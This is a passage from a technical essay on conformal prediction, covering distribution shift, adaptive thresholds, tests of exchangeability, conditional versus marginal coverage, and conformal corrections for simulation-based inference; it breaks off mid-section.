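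Prinster and colleagues assume that the relation between a protein and its activity stays the same, but the choice of protein may depend on everything measured so far. The system's designers wrote the selection rule, so they know the probability of each choice and do not have to estimate a density ratio. The exact weights also account for the different choices the system would have made if the earlier results had come in another order. In simulated protein design and in active learning, where a model selects its own training examples, the method maintained coverage when leading alternatives did not.

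The assumption that the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed looks reasonable for proteins, because a protein's activity does not depend on why someone measured it. It is harder to defend for an agent whose actions alter the system it is predicting, because those actions can change the relation as well as the inputs.

### Every correction needs some knowledge of the shift

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica argues that there is no "knowledge-free" way around a violated assumption, contrary to vendors and researchers who sometimes describe conformal prediction as robust to shift in general. She also warns against treating the nonconformity score as a detector of unusual patients. The score compares a candidate answer with what the model learned, and a model can be confidently wrong about a patient unlike any in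 its training data. The wrong diagnosis then gets a low score and enters the prediction set, while the right one gets a high score and may be left out.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that guarantees coverage under every covariate shift in a chosen class. The user does not have to say which of these shifts will occur, but must still choose the class in advance.

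A simpler version, from an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, shows how allowing a larger class of shifts raises the threshold. The user computes the weighted threshold for every density ratio that seems possible and takes the highest. In the nursing-home example, if the investigators know only that nursing homes will account for between 20 and 80 percent of new outbreaks, the highest threshold is 4.22, which gives at least 90 percent coverage throughout that range. If they cannot rule out any share, they need 4.605, which gives 90 percent coverage in nursing homes and 99 percent in hospitals. This increase is tolerable with two kinds of institution, but if the class contains every possible shift in detailed ward records, the sets may have to be too large to be useful.

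### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

Adaptive conformal inference replaces knowledge of the shift with feedback. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each prediction the user learns the true answer and adjusts the miscoverage level for the next one:

α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + γ(α − err(*t*)),

where err(*t*) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger.

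A close relative adjusts the threshold directly and is easier to analyse:

*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + η(err(*t*) − α).

With α = 0.1 and a step size η of 0.05, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a miss and falls by 0.005 after a hit, so nine hits cancel one miss. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and *B*. Once the threshold exceeds *B*, the set contains every answer, so the next prediction must be a hit and the threshold falls. Once it is below 0, the set is empty, so the next prediction must be a miss and the threshold rises. It therefore never moves more than one step outside the range. Adding up all the updates shows that the threshold's total movement equals η times the number of misses beyond the accepted share. A bounded threshold therefore means a bounded number of excess misses, and after *T* cases

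|share of misses − α| ≤ (*B* + η) / (η*T*).

For scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, the share of misses after 1,000 cases must be between 7.9 and 12.1 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* emphasises that this holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary picks.

The guarantee is general because it requires little of each individual set. A procedure that returned the set of all possible answers nine times, then an empty set, and repeated this forever would miss exactly 10 percent of the time without looking at the data. The adaptive method can behave similarly. The textbook states that with a constant step size and independent, identically distributed data, the threshold keeps swinging, so the probability of covering the next answer comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. Ordinary conformal prediction would be steadier on such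 data.

Shrinking the steps over time makes the threshold settle at the right value, provided that the model and the data settle too, but it also weakens the long-run bound. With steps of *t*^(−0.6) and scores between 0 and 1, the bound allows a deviation of 12.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases, compared with the 2.1 points given above. Small steps also make the threshold react slowly to a late change.

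The threshold can adapt slowly even with a constant step size. In the exponential example, it has to climb from 2.303 to about 4.605. The scores in that example have no upper limit, so the bound doesn't apply, but we can still calculate how the threshold moves on average. With a step size of 0.05, coverage takes roughly 560 new cases to reach 88 percent. That is under two weeks for an electricity company that makes a forecast every half hour, but more than a century for a hospital with a few outbreaks a year.

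Prinster and colleagues distinguish weighted methods, which use knowledge of the shift to correct a set before the user relies on it, from adaptive methods, which adjust after misses have happened. The difference matters to a user with one decision to make, because adaptive methods target the long-run share of misses. That target is sensible for thousands of similar forecasts, but it gives little assurance about any one of them.

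### Detecting a shift by betting against exchangeability

Before correcting for a shift, a user can test for one with conformal p-values. When the true answer to case *t* arrives, let *p*(*t*) be the case's p-value among the first *t* cases, which is low if its score is unusually high. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the rank argument shows that *p*(*t*) is equally likely to be 1/*t*, 2/*t* and so on up to 1.

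Vovk proved in 2002 that these p-values are also independent of one another. The rank of the latest case among the first *t* does not depend on the order in which the earlier ones arrived, and the earlier p-values depend only on that order. In the urn example, one miss made the next more likely because all the new cases shared a fixed threshold. Adding every settled case to the calibration set removes that dependence.

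A conformal test martingale turns the p-values into a series of bets against exchangeability. The user starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

(1 − λ*p*(*t*)) / (1 − λ/2),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.8, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.6, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 cuts it to a third. If the data are exchangeable, the bets do not favour the user, and the expected stake never grows. An inequality due to Ville then shows that the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring goes on. A user who sees it reach 20 has good evidence of a shift.

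In the exponential example, suppose there are thousands of old files and the betting starts with the first new case. The logarithm of the stake then grows by about 0.13 per case on average, so the stake takes around 23 new cases to reach 20. If the user had guessed the form of the shift, the best bet would multiply the stake by 1/(2√*p*) and need only about 10 cases. Starting too early can delay detection, because the stake tends to shrink while nothing is wrong. After 100 ordinary cases it would typically have fallen by a factor of nearly 6,000, and the simple bet would need almost 70 further cases to recover.

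A stake that stays low does not prove that the data are exchangeable. The bets above increase the stake only when new scores are unusually high, and a shift may be too small or too recent to detect.

The test also needs the true answer to every case, because it ranks scores computed from those answers. Late answers therefore delay the warning, and answers to an open scientific question may never arrive. A user can run the test on the inputs alone, with a score that ignores the answer. This would reveal that a hospital had begun to receive different kinds of patients, but not that the relation between inputs and answers had changed. In the example with the poor virus test, it would find no difference between the confirmed and open outbreaks, because their ward records were the same.

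## Coverage on average and coverage for the case at hand

A hospital whose new patients are exchangeable with its old ones gets the coverage it asked for, but some of its patients may get far less. Suppose a model predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the conformal interval extends 6 mmHg to each side of the prediction. The prediction is off by 2 mmHg on average for patients aged 25 or over, who make up nine tenths of the total, and by 10 mmHg for younger patients. If the size of the error follows an exponential distribution in both groups, the interval contains the true change for 95 percent of the older patients but only 45 percent of the younger ones. Overall coverage is

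0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90,

which is exactly the target. Among 1,000 patients the hospital would expect 100 misses, 55 of them among the 100 younger patients.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They point out that coverage for patients under 25 could be zero, as long as higher coverage for everyone else made up for it. In drug discovery, a model could likewise be overconfident about the most promising compounds, which are the ones chemists care about, and still reach its target coverage across all compounds.

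### Five kinds of coverage

Coverage is always a probability, and its meaning depends on what stays fixed while everything else varies.

| Kind of coverage | What stays fixed | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Nothing | Calibration sets and new cases |
| Calibration-set-conditional | The calibration set | New cases |
| Group-conditional | The group that the new input belongs to | Calibration sets and new cases in that group |
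| Label-conditional | The true answer | Calibration sets and new cases with that answer |
| Input-conditional | The exact input | Calibration sets and possible answers for that input |

Calibration-set-conditional coverage follows a Beta distribution, and more calibration cases bring it closer to the target. They would not improve coverage for the younger patients, because the 6 mmHg threshold is already right for the population as a whole. Even a million more cases would leave coverage at 95 and 45 percent.

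Input-conditional coverage implies coverage for every group, because a group's coverage is an average over its members. But it does not imply label-conditional coverage. If 90 percent of outbreaks with a given ward record come from food and 10 percent from a virus, the set {food} has 90 percent coverage for that record but misses every viral outbreak.

### Why no method can cover every input

A patient would like input-conditional coverage, because it holds for people with exactly the same age, history and symptoms. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee it for every data distribution. Barber and colleagues state the theorem for numerical outcomes and inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly. If a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input under every distribution, its sets have infinite expected length at almost every such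 input.

The proof compares two distributions of patients. The first can be any distribution. The second differs only in a region around one input, so small that only one patient in a million falls inside it, where the outcomes are spread evenly over a range of length *M*. With 1,000 calibration cases, the chance that any of them falls in the region is below 0.1 percent, so the method's data could almost always have come equally well from either distribution.

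The guarantee must also hold for the changed distribution, so at inputs in the region, a 90 percent set must contain at least 90 percent of the range on average. The calibration data are almost always the same under the original distribution, so the set's average length at these inputs must be at least 0.899*M* under that distribution too. Since *M* can be as large as we like, the average length is infinite.

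Duchi quotes a stronger version, in which the set itself has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. A method that ignores the data can attain this bound exactly. For α = 0.1, it returns every possible number with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise. This gives 90 percent coverage at every input, but the sets carry no information about the outcome.

The same argument applies to a list of labels. If one of ten causes is certain inside the tiny region, the set must include that cause 90 percent of the time. This holds for each cause in turn, so the set must contain nine of the ten on average, as many as the program with random scores needed.

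Lee and Ren (2025) give an intuition for the difficulty in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. When inputs are continuous, no calibration case has the same input as the new one, so the data contain no direct information about how outcomes vary at that input. The theorem therefore does not apply to inputs that recur, such as the type of institution. If we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, coverage at each input can approach the target as the data grow, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

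### Regions of any shape

A hospital might accept low coverage for a few unusual patients if coverage were high in every large group. Barber and colleagues make this precise by requiring coverage of at least 1 − α in every region of inputs with probability δ or more. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients must have at least 90 percent coverage.

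There is a simple way to achieve this. Run ordinary conformal prediction with a miscoverage level of αδ, here 0.01. The misses in a group cannot outnumber all the misses, so

P(group) × P(miss, given the group) ≤ αδ,

and dividing by P(group), which is at least δ, gives a miss rate of at most α in the group. The table shows what this costs when the errors follow a normal curve with the same scatter everywhere.

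| Smallest group protected | Marginal coverage needed | Minimum number of calibration cases | Interval length in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 90% | 9 | 3.3 |
| 10% of patients | 99% | 99 | 5.2 |
| 1% of patients | 99.9% | 999 | 6.6 |

In the blood-pressure example, the interval would have to extend 23 mmHg to each side for every patient. Younger patients would then get 90 percent coverage, but older patients' intervals would be nearly four times as long as before and would almost always contain the true value.

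Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this when inputs never recur. We can see why in the patternless world from the argument about probability intervals, where the records fully determine the outcomes but no method can detect this. Each input there has a single outcome, which its prediction set either contains or misses, so the inputs with misses form a region. Coverage in this region is zero, so its probability must be below δ for the guarantee to hold. We can then add other inputs until the total probability reaches δ, and the miss rate in the enlarged region is the probability of the missed inputs divided by δ. To keep that rate at or below α, the missed inputs must have a total probability of at most αδ, so the method needs marginal coverage of at least 1 − αδ.

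This argument does not cover methods that sometimes return an empty set at random, though Barber and colleagues' bound allows for them. In the table's examples, returning empty sets this way would shorten the intervals by less than half a percent.

### Groups and labels chosen in advance

The demand is much easier to meet if the user names the groups beforehand. Mondrian conformal prediction divides the inputs into non-overlapping groups and computes a separate threshold from the calibration cases in each. The rank argument then applies within every group, so coverage is at least 1 − α in each. Fong and Holmes did this with their five simulated groups.

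In the blood-pressure example, the interval would extend 4.6 mmHg to each side for older patients and 23 mmHg for younger ones. The average is 6.4 mmHg, only about 8 percent more than the single threshold of 6 mmHg, which covered far too few of the younger patients.

The main drawback of separate thresholds is that they need more data. If a tenth of 500 calibration patients are young, their threshold depends on 50 cases, and its coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a threshold based on all 500. The minimum of 9 cases at α = 0.1 also applies to each group. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient define 1,024 groups, which would require at least 9,216 cases even if the patients were spread evenly. Someone calibrating a model that ranks scientific hypotheses could set a separate threshold for each field, but a field with fewer than nine settled questions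 would get sets that contain every candidate.

Label-conditional coverage similarly uses a separate threshold for each label, computed from the calibration cases whose true answer was that label. The user compares each candidate label with its own threshold. This prevents the result in Sadinle and colleagues' example, where the smallest sets covered only 9 percent of the rare class. It also protects against label shift, because 90 percent coverage for every label gives at least 90 percent for any mixture of labels.

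In the earlier example with the poor virus test, a single threshold gave the set {food}, which was right for only a fifth of the unconfirmed outbreaks. A separate threshold for each cause would have put both causes in every set, and this doesn't require knowing how many of the unconfirmed outbreaks were viral. However, with separate thresholds, a cause with too few confirmed cases can never be ruled out.

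*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this to groups defined by inputs and labels together, such as viral outbreaks in nursing homes, and to shifts in which both can change. Its bound on the gap between a group's coverage and the target has three terms, each divided by the group's probability. One of these terms alone is 27 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, with 10,000 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence. It falls to 2.7 points with a million calibration cases. The actual gap may be much smaller, but users with a few hundred calibration cases cannot rely on the bound.

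### Thresholds that vary with the input

Patients belong to several groups at once, and each group may need a different threshold. A 75-year-old woman with diabetes, for example, belongs to the groups for women, people over 70 and people with diabetes. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every group and give each patient the highest one that applies. This maintains coverage within each group, but it can produce very wide intervals, and with many groups the computation may be infeasible.

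The collection of groups also has to be fairly simple. Barber and colleagues measure its complexity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. For groups consisting of all patients within some distance of a given point, this dimension is one more than the number of measurements per patient. When the dimension is small compared with δ*n*, their intervals are about as short as any of that form could be. When it is at least 2*n* + 2, and the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data, no method can do better than the bound for regions of any shape. Neural networks often describe each input by thousands of numbers. With 2,048 numbers per image and 1,023 or fewer calibration images, that bound would apply even to a guarantee for "all images similar to this one".

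Gibbs, Cherian and Candès take a different approach in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*. They start from the fact that a method has input-conditional coverage of exactly 1 − α if and only if

E[ *f*(*X*) · (hit − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every function *f* of the input, where "hit" is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. Requiring this only for constant functions gives marginal coverage. Adding a function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives coverage for that group, and the groups may overlap. A non-negative *f* can also describe a covariate shift that makes some inputs more common, which is why the same method protects against a chosen class of shifts.

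The user picks *d* such functions, and the threshold becomes a weighted sum of them:

*q*(*x*) = β₁φ₁(*x*) + … + β_*d*φ_*d*(*x*).

Quantile regression finds the weights. For α = 0.1, it applies a penalty of 0.9 for every unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for every unit by which a score falls below it. The total penalty is lowest when nine scores fall below the threshold for every one above it, and with several functions this balance must hold for each. As in full conformal prediction, the fit includes the new case, using each candidate's score in turn, but the underlying model needs training only once.

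For a collection of groups, coverage in each group *G* is then at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((*n* + 1) · P(*G*)).

With 20 groups and 9,999 calibration cases, coverage is between 90 and 92 percent for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. With 999 cases, the upper bound exceeds 100 percent. A randomised version gives exactly 90 percent coverage in every group, regardless of the number of calibration cases. In one simulation with a single input between 0 and 5, the groups were all 55 sub-ranges with endpoints at multiples of 0.5, and the prediction intervals adapted to the scatter across the whole range.

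The method cannot achieve exact coverage for a class of functions rich enough to describe any shift, but it can still estimate its coverage under a particular shift. In a simulation, these estimates closely matched the observed coverage. Such an estimate may be more useful to an auditor than a 90 percent figure that holds only on average.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the stronger guarantee tends to make the sets larger. The method also has to solve a new optimisation problem for every test case.

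Duchi studied a faster variant that fits the threshold function once, without the new case, and proved that its coverage is close to the target for most calibration sets. Coverage may fall short by an amount that shrinks roughly like √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of functions and *n* is the number of calibration cases, whereas the slower method's error shrinks like *d*/*n*. With 10 functions and 10,000 cases, these amounts are 3.2 and 0.1 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. When *d* is large relative to *n*, the faster variant's coverage tends to fall below the target, and Duchi knows of no simple correction.

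Duchi tested the variants on photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 10,000 images for calibration. He measured coverage on slices that each contained a fifth of the test images, selected along random directions in the network's representation of the images. With a single threshold, coverage varied considerably between slices. Both adaptive methods stayed near the 90 percent target, and the fast one took about 1/8,000 of the other's computing time. The test was small, and the slices came from the same directions that the threshold functions used, so it does not show how either method would perform on unanticipated groups.

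### Limiting how uneven the misses are

Lee and Ren treat the miss rate as a function of the input and limit the size of that function, without naming particular groups. The measure they focus on is the L² norm, the square root of the average squared miss rate. For the blood-pressure example it is

√(0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²) = 0.18,

although the average miss rate is 0.10. If every patient had a miss rate of 0.10, the norm would be 0.10 as well, so a limit on the norm penalises unevenness. An average miss rate of 0.10 allows up to 20 percent of patients to have a miss rate of 0.5 or more. A norm of 0.10 allows at most 4 percent. Higher powers are stricter still, and in the limit they lead back to the impossible demand for coverage at every input.

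Lee and Ren, for instance, apply the limit to a miss rate smoothed by averaging over inputs near each point. Without smoothing, this measure also fails in the patternless world. Every miss rate there is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing, and a norm of 0.10 would require 99 percent marginal coverage. With smoothing, their method has an exact guarantee for any number of cases and any distribution. In their experiments, its sets were no larger than ordinary conformal sets when the ordinary sets already had even coverage. The user still has to decide how wide an area to average over, and although the guarantee limits how common areas with poor coverage can be, a given patient may still fall in one.

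Since no method can guarantee coverage at every input, users also need ways to look for inputs where coverage fails. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, by Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, describes this evaluation as a persistent challenge in its own right. In the blood-pressure example, comparing miss rates by age would have revealed the problem immediately, but the user would have had to think of checking age.

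### The dispute over average guarantees

In early 2024 the computer scientist Ben Recht argued in a series of blog posts that marginal guarantees are often not very useful. Jessica (2024), in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, summarises his case and agrees with much of it. People want coverage for the case in front of them, which distribution-free methods cannot guarantee. Decisions based on a prediction also often change the data, which breaks exchangeability. Recht also complained that researchers care more about having a guarantee than about the width of the intervals, since one can get 95 percent coverage from two data points. With so few points, split conformal prediction reaches that coverage by including every possible answer.

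His most contentious claim was that if people can correct a bad decision later, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". This seems fair for a long series of small, reversible decisions. But one commenter replied that many medical decisions leave little room for correction, because the options after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than the original ones.

John Cherian, who developed the shift-class method with Gibbs and Candès, replied to Recht in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*. He imagines an admissions officer who wants a range for a student's final grade and asks whether the guarantee holds for her own calibration set and for this particular applicant. The post addresses the question about her calibration set by comparing the conformal threshold with the naive one, which lacks the "+ 1" correction. With 100 cases, average coverage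 is 89.1 percent for the naive threshold and 90.1 percent for the conformal one. Coverage for a given calibration set can easily be 3 points off with either threshold, so the correction is smaller than the sampling error.

Cherian concludes that conformal prediction mainly removes a bias from an estimated threshold, and that the split method's real contribution is the choice of score and the setting aside of cases. The correction matters most when the miscoverage level and the calibration set are small. At α = 0.01 with 100 calibration cases, the naive threshold misses 2 percent of the time, twice the accepted rate. This defence of the procedure is persuasive, but it gives up much of what enthusiasts claim for the guarantee. It also does not answer the applicant's question, which was the more serious part of Recht's criticism.

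Recht also argued that conformal methods conflate the probability that the algorithm is correct with the probability that the prediction is correct. Sets with a single label show how this can mislead. Suppose half of all patients get one diagnosis, which is right 82 percent of the time, and the rest get several, which include the right one 98 percent of the time. Overall coverage is 90 percent, but a doctor who sees a single diagnosis from a "90 percent" method will probably trust it more than she should.

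Jessica replies to Recht that the value of a set depends on who uses it and what they would have seen otherwise. A hurried doctor who sees several possible skin conditions might recognise one she had overlooked, or the extra labels might distract her. Researchers who commented on Jessica's post reported a pre-registered randomised trial in which people completed tasks more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. This suggests that the varying size of the conformal sets was useful.

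In her post on medical decisions, Jessica also criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* for describing conformal prediction as producing "personalized measures of uncertainty". A set depends on the patient's own data, but that does not give it 90 percent coverage for similar patients. She thinks skeptics make the opposite mistake when they dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest one has only marginal coverage, and overlook those with guarantees for groups, labels or classes of shifts. She seems right about the skeptics, although each of those guarantees applies only to what the user chose in advance.

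A newer criticism concerns forecasts of a whole probability distribution. In *Marginally Useful*, Cotton argues against the common practice of pooling the errors from all calibration cases and attaching the same spread to every prediction. He says this guarantees a permanent loss in the logarithmic score, which is better when a forecast gives higher probability to what happens. In the blood-pressure example, pooling would give young and old patients the same spread of errors, and more data would only make the estimate of that shared spread more precise. The criticism applies to pooling, so scores or thresholds that adapt to the patient can avoid at least part of the loss.

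The value of average coverage also depends on who is affected by the misses. The commenter who works with health insurance claims finds conformal prediction sensible for processing claims in batches, where the overall error rate is what matters. As a patient, he is less impressed. A hospital might catch nearly every case of a disease in its population by ordering a biopsy whenever the predicted probability reaches 1 percent, but he does not think this makes the invasive test worthwhile for him.

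## Covering hidden parameters when a simulator supplies the true values

Every calibration case so far has had an answer that someone could look up, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure or the cause of an outbreak. But the rate at which a virus passes between neighbouring beds, a parameter in a model of how outbreaks spread, stays unknown even after the outbreak ends. The corrected Bayesian regressions gave sets for a patient's outcome but none for the scatter, which is also a hidden parameter.

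Scientists often have a simulator, a program that runs such a model forward. Given a transmission rate, it spreads the virus from bed to bed at random and produces a synthetic ward record. Computing the likelihood of a real record is much harder, because it requires summing the probabilities of every chain of infections that could have produced it. Simulation-based inference avoids this sum by training a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to estimate the posterior. Scientists can then calibrate the network on further simulated pairs, because they know the transmission rate used to generate each one.

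### Calibration cases from a simulator

The procedure is split conformal prediction with a parameter θ in place of the answer *y*:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with this value to get data *x*, and store the pair (θ, *x*).
3. Repeat until there are *n* pairs, none of which the network saw in training, and compute the nonconformity score of the true θ in each.
4. Set the threshold from these scores and form the set for the real data as before.

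The simulated pairs are independent draws from p(θ) · p(*x* | θ). If the real parameter and data are another such draw, the rank argument applies and the set contains the true parameter with probability at least 1 − α.

The parameter can also be an explanation from a finite list. In the hospital example, the investigators would draw "salad" with probability 0.50, "virus" with 0.30 and "water tank" with 0.20, then simulate ward records for the cause they drew. They can use each pair of cause and simulated records like a file in which a laboratory had settled the cause. But they need a program that can generate records under every explanation, and if an explanation exists only as an English sentence, someone has to write that program.

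A fast simulator can produce many calibration cases with known parameter values. A miscoverage level of 0.001 requires at least 999 cases, which a simulator could generate overnight but a hospital might never collect. With 20,000 simulated cases and a 90 percent target, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points.

### Overconfident posteriors

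*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) showed that the estimated posteriors badly needed correcting. The paper tested the main algorithms on seven simulators, including models of an epidemic, particle collisions and merging black holes, using between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. It measured how often credible sets contained the true parameter in new simulated pairs of parameters and observations. Every algorithm produced sets with too little coverage on at least one problem. Coverage tended to be worse with fewer training simulations, but it was sometimes still too low with many.

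Scientists use such sets to rule out parameter values, so a set that is too small does more harm than one that is too large. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, relates this to Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting theories. An overconfident approximation can lead scientists to reject a correct theory, whereas the only risk with an underconfident one is that they fail to reject a wrong theory. The usual measures of distance from the true posterior don't distinguish between these errors. Hermans and colleagues give an example in which a classifier distinguishes the true posterior equally well from one that is too narrow and one that is too wide.

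Their simplest remedy was to average the posteriors of five networks, which raised coverage, but not always to the target. Delaunoy's thesis develops two others. One, called "balancing", adds a penalty during training that discourages overconfidence. The other uses Bayesian neural networks, which help when simulations take too much computation to run many of them. In tests, both made the posteriors less overconfident, but neither has a finite-sample guarantee.

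Hermans and colleagues also suggested relabelling the sets with their measured coverage. If a network's 99.9 percent credible sets contain the true parameter in 90 percent of simulated pairs, the user can report them as 90 percent sets. This is close to conformal prediction and has the same weakness, which is that coverage doesn't show whether the network uses the data. A network that always returned the prior would have perfect coverage.

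### The first conformal corrections

*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) applies the correction to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The training objective defines "closest", and some objectives favour approximations that cover one peak of the posterior and miss the rest. The nonconformity score is 1/*q*(θ | *x*), where *q* is the approximate posterior density.

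The table compares three objectives on a time series with two unknown parameters, in which the size of each shock depends on the previous shock. It gives coverage at a target of 90 percent and the average area of the corrected sets at 95 percent.

| Training objective | Coverage before | Coverage after | Area of the corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence lower bound | 2% | 90% | 1.32 |
| Importance-weighted lower bound | 33% | 90% | 1.42 |
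| Forward divergence | 88% | 90% | 0.75 |

All three objectives end up with the same coverage, but the one that needed the least correction gives the smallest sets. The method therefore computes thresholds for several approximations and picks the one with the smallest sets. Picking an approximation on the calibration set breaks the guarantee, so Patel and colleagues draw a second calibration set from the simulator after the choice. With real data, a second set would use up scarce cases, but here it only takes more simulations.

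Another test used a simulator of galaxy spectra with eleven parameters. For a network trained with the evidence lower bound, the conformal correction raised coverage at the 90 percent target from 58 percent to 90 percent. At the 95 percent target, the corrected sets had an infinite estimated volume. The network had given some true parameters a density numerically indistinguishable from zero, and a set that has to include such values excludes almost nothing.

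Baragatti, Casenave and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation with Deep Learning and Conformal prediction*, started from an older method. Approximate Bayesian computation draws many parameter values, simulates data from each and keeps the values whose data most resemble the real ones. The user has to decide how to summarise the data, how to measure resemblance and how much of it to require. Baragatti and colleagues replaced all three choices with a neural network that predicts the parameters directly. They ran it many times on the same data with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and combined the spread of the predictions with the network's own estimate of the noise into a covariance matrix *V*. The nonconformity score is the distance from the average prediction m(*x*), measured in units of this uncertainty:

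*s*(*x*, θ) = √( (θ − m(*x*))ᵀ *V*(*x*)⁻¹ (θ − m(*x*)) )

The resulting sets are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions. On a standard time-series problem with two parameters and a 95 percent target, they contained the true values in 94.5 percent of 1,000 tests. An earlier neural version of approximate Bayesian computation covered the true values in 75.6 percent, with ellipses less than half as large. Ordinary approximate Bayesian computation with well-chosen summary statistics reached 95.1 percent, and its ellipses were about 7 percent larger than the conformal ones, so the conformal method improved on it only slightly. On a second problem, a random-forest method with no conformal correction had 98 percent coverage and intervals about 40 percent shorter than the conformal ones, though that test had only 100 cases.

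The coverage guarantee in Baragatti and colleagues' method applies to the parameter, because the true values in the calibration set are the parameters that went into the simulator. They describe their result as a confidence interval attached to the posterior mean, but the guarantee doesn't cover that quantity, since its true value is not in the calibration set.

### One threshold for all data, or several

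Both corrections guarantee only average coverage. Suppose half of all data sets are informative and give a normal posterior with a standard deviation of 1, the other half give one with a standard deviation of 10, and the network estimates both posteriors perfectly. A single density threshold with 90 percent average coverage then gives 99 percent coverage for the informative data sets and 81 percent for the others, because a wide posterior has a low density everywhere and more of it falls below the threshold.

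Patel and colleagues state that with an exact posterior, their method would return the usual credible sets and have the right coverage for every data set. The example shows that this claim fails when posteriors differ in width. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) make the same point in general terms in *CP4SBI*. Adding calibration pairs does not fix this, because the single threshold converges to a quantile of the scores from all data sets together. No method can guarantee exact coverage for every data set without assumptions, so they propose two ways to get closer.

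One method uses a regression tree to predict the score from the data through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than ten patients fell ill on the first day. Data sets with the same answers form a region, and each region gets its own threshold from the calibration pairs in it. The tree groups data sets with similar scores, so in the example it could separate the informative data from the rest. Coverage is at least 1 − α in every region if the regions and the thresholds are computed from separate parts of the calibration set.

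The other transforms the score. For given data, the network generates 1,000 parameter values from its estimated posterior, and the new score of θ is the share of them that score no higher than θ did originally:

*s′*(*x*, θ) = (number of draws with *s*(*x*, θ_*j*) ≤ *s*(*x*, θ)) / 1,000

If the original score is the negative posterior density, *s′* is the lowest level at which the network's credible set contains θ. A single threshold on *s′* therefore keeps the network's credible sets but changes their stated levels. Hermans and colleagues had suggested much the same relabeling, and conformal prediction adds a finite-sample guarantee. In the example, the threshold would be about 0.90, and coverage would be 90 percent for both kinds of data. If the network halved every standard deviation, the threshold would rise to 0.999 and coverage would still be 90 percent for both.

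The transformation works less well when the network's errors are uneven. If the network's standard deviation were half the true value for half the data sets and correct for the rest, the threshold would be about 0.991, and coverage would be 81 percent where the network was overconfident and 99 percent elsewhere. Cabezas and colleagues show that coverage for given data differs from the threshold by at most √(δ/2), where δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimated posterior from the true one, a measure of how much the two differ. At δ = 0.02, coverage could be off by up to 10 percentage points. The tree can find regions where the network is overconfident even when the estimated posterior is inaccurate, but it needs enough calibration pairs in each region.

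### How the two versions performed

Cabezas and colleagues used ten benchmark problems with 10,000 simulations each, 80 percent for training the network and 20 percent for calibrating it. The target coverage was 90 percent. They could measure coverage for individual data sets and average its distance from the target because samples from the true posterior are available for these problems.

With the most common kind of network, average coverage stayed near 90 percent, and on eight of the ten problems both versions came significantly closer to the target than alternatives such as the single threshold and the network's uncorrected credible sets. The clearest exception was Lotka–Volterra, a model of predator and prey populations, where the single threshold did best. For that problem and at least five others, only ten data sets had samples from the true posterior, so the comparison covers a small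 part of what the simulator can produce.

With 2,000 simulations, the tree version did about as well as the single threshold. It had 400 calibration pairs and required at least 75 in each region, so it could form at most five regions. The coverage of a threshold set from 75 pairs has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, so noise probably cancelled much of what the tree gained by separating the data sets. The transformed score uses all 400 pairs to set one threshold, and it was among the best methods on nine of the ten problems. With 20,000 simulations, the tree version and the transformed score were each among the best on seven problems, and the single threshold on five.

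The theorem for the tree method requires separate calibration pairs for choosing the regions and for setting the thresholds, but the tested implementation uses all the pairs for both, so the theorem does not cover it. A tree fitted to the same scores that set the thresholds can draw its boundaries around a few high ones, which would make the threshold in a neighboring region too low. Cabezas and colleagues report that skipping the split made little difference to average coverage, which is plausible with at least 300 pairs per region, as in the main test. Anyone with a fast simulator can restore the split by running more simulations. The transformed score needs no split, because its formula depends only on the network.

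### A guarantee under the prior and the simulator

The coverage in all these results is an average over simulated pairs, and Hermans and colleagues point out that it can be computed in two ways:

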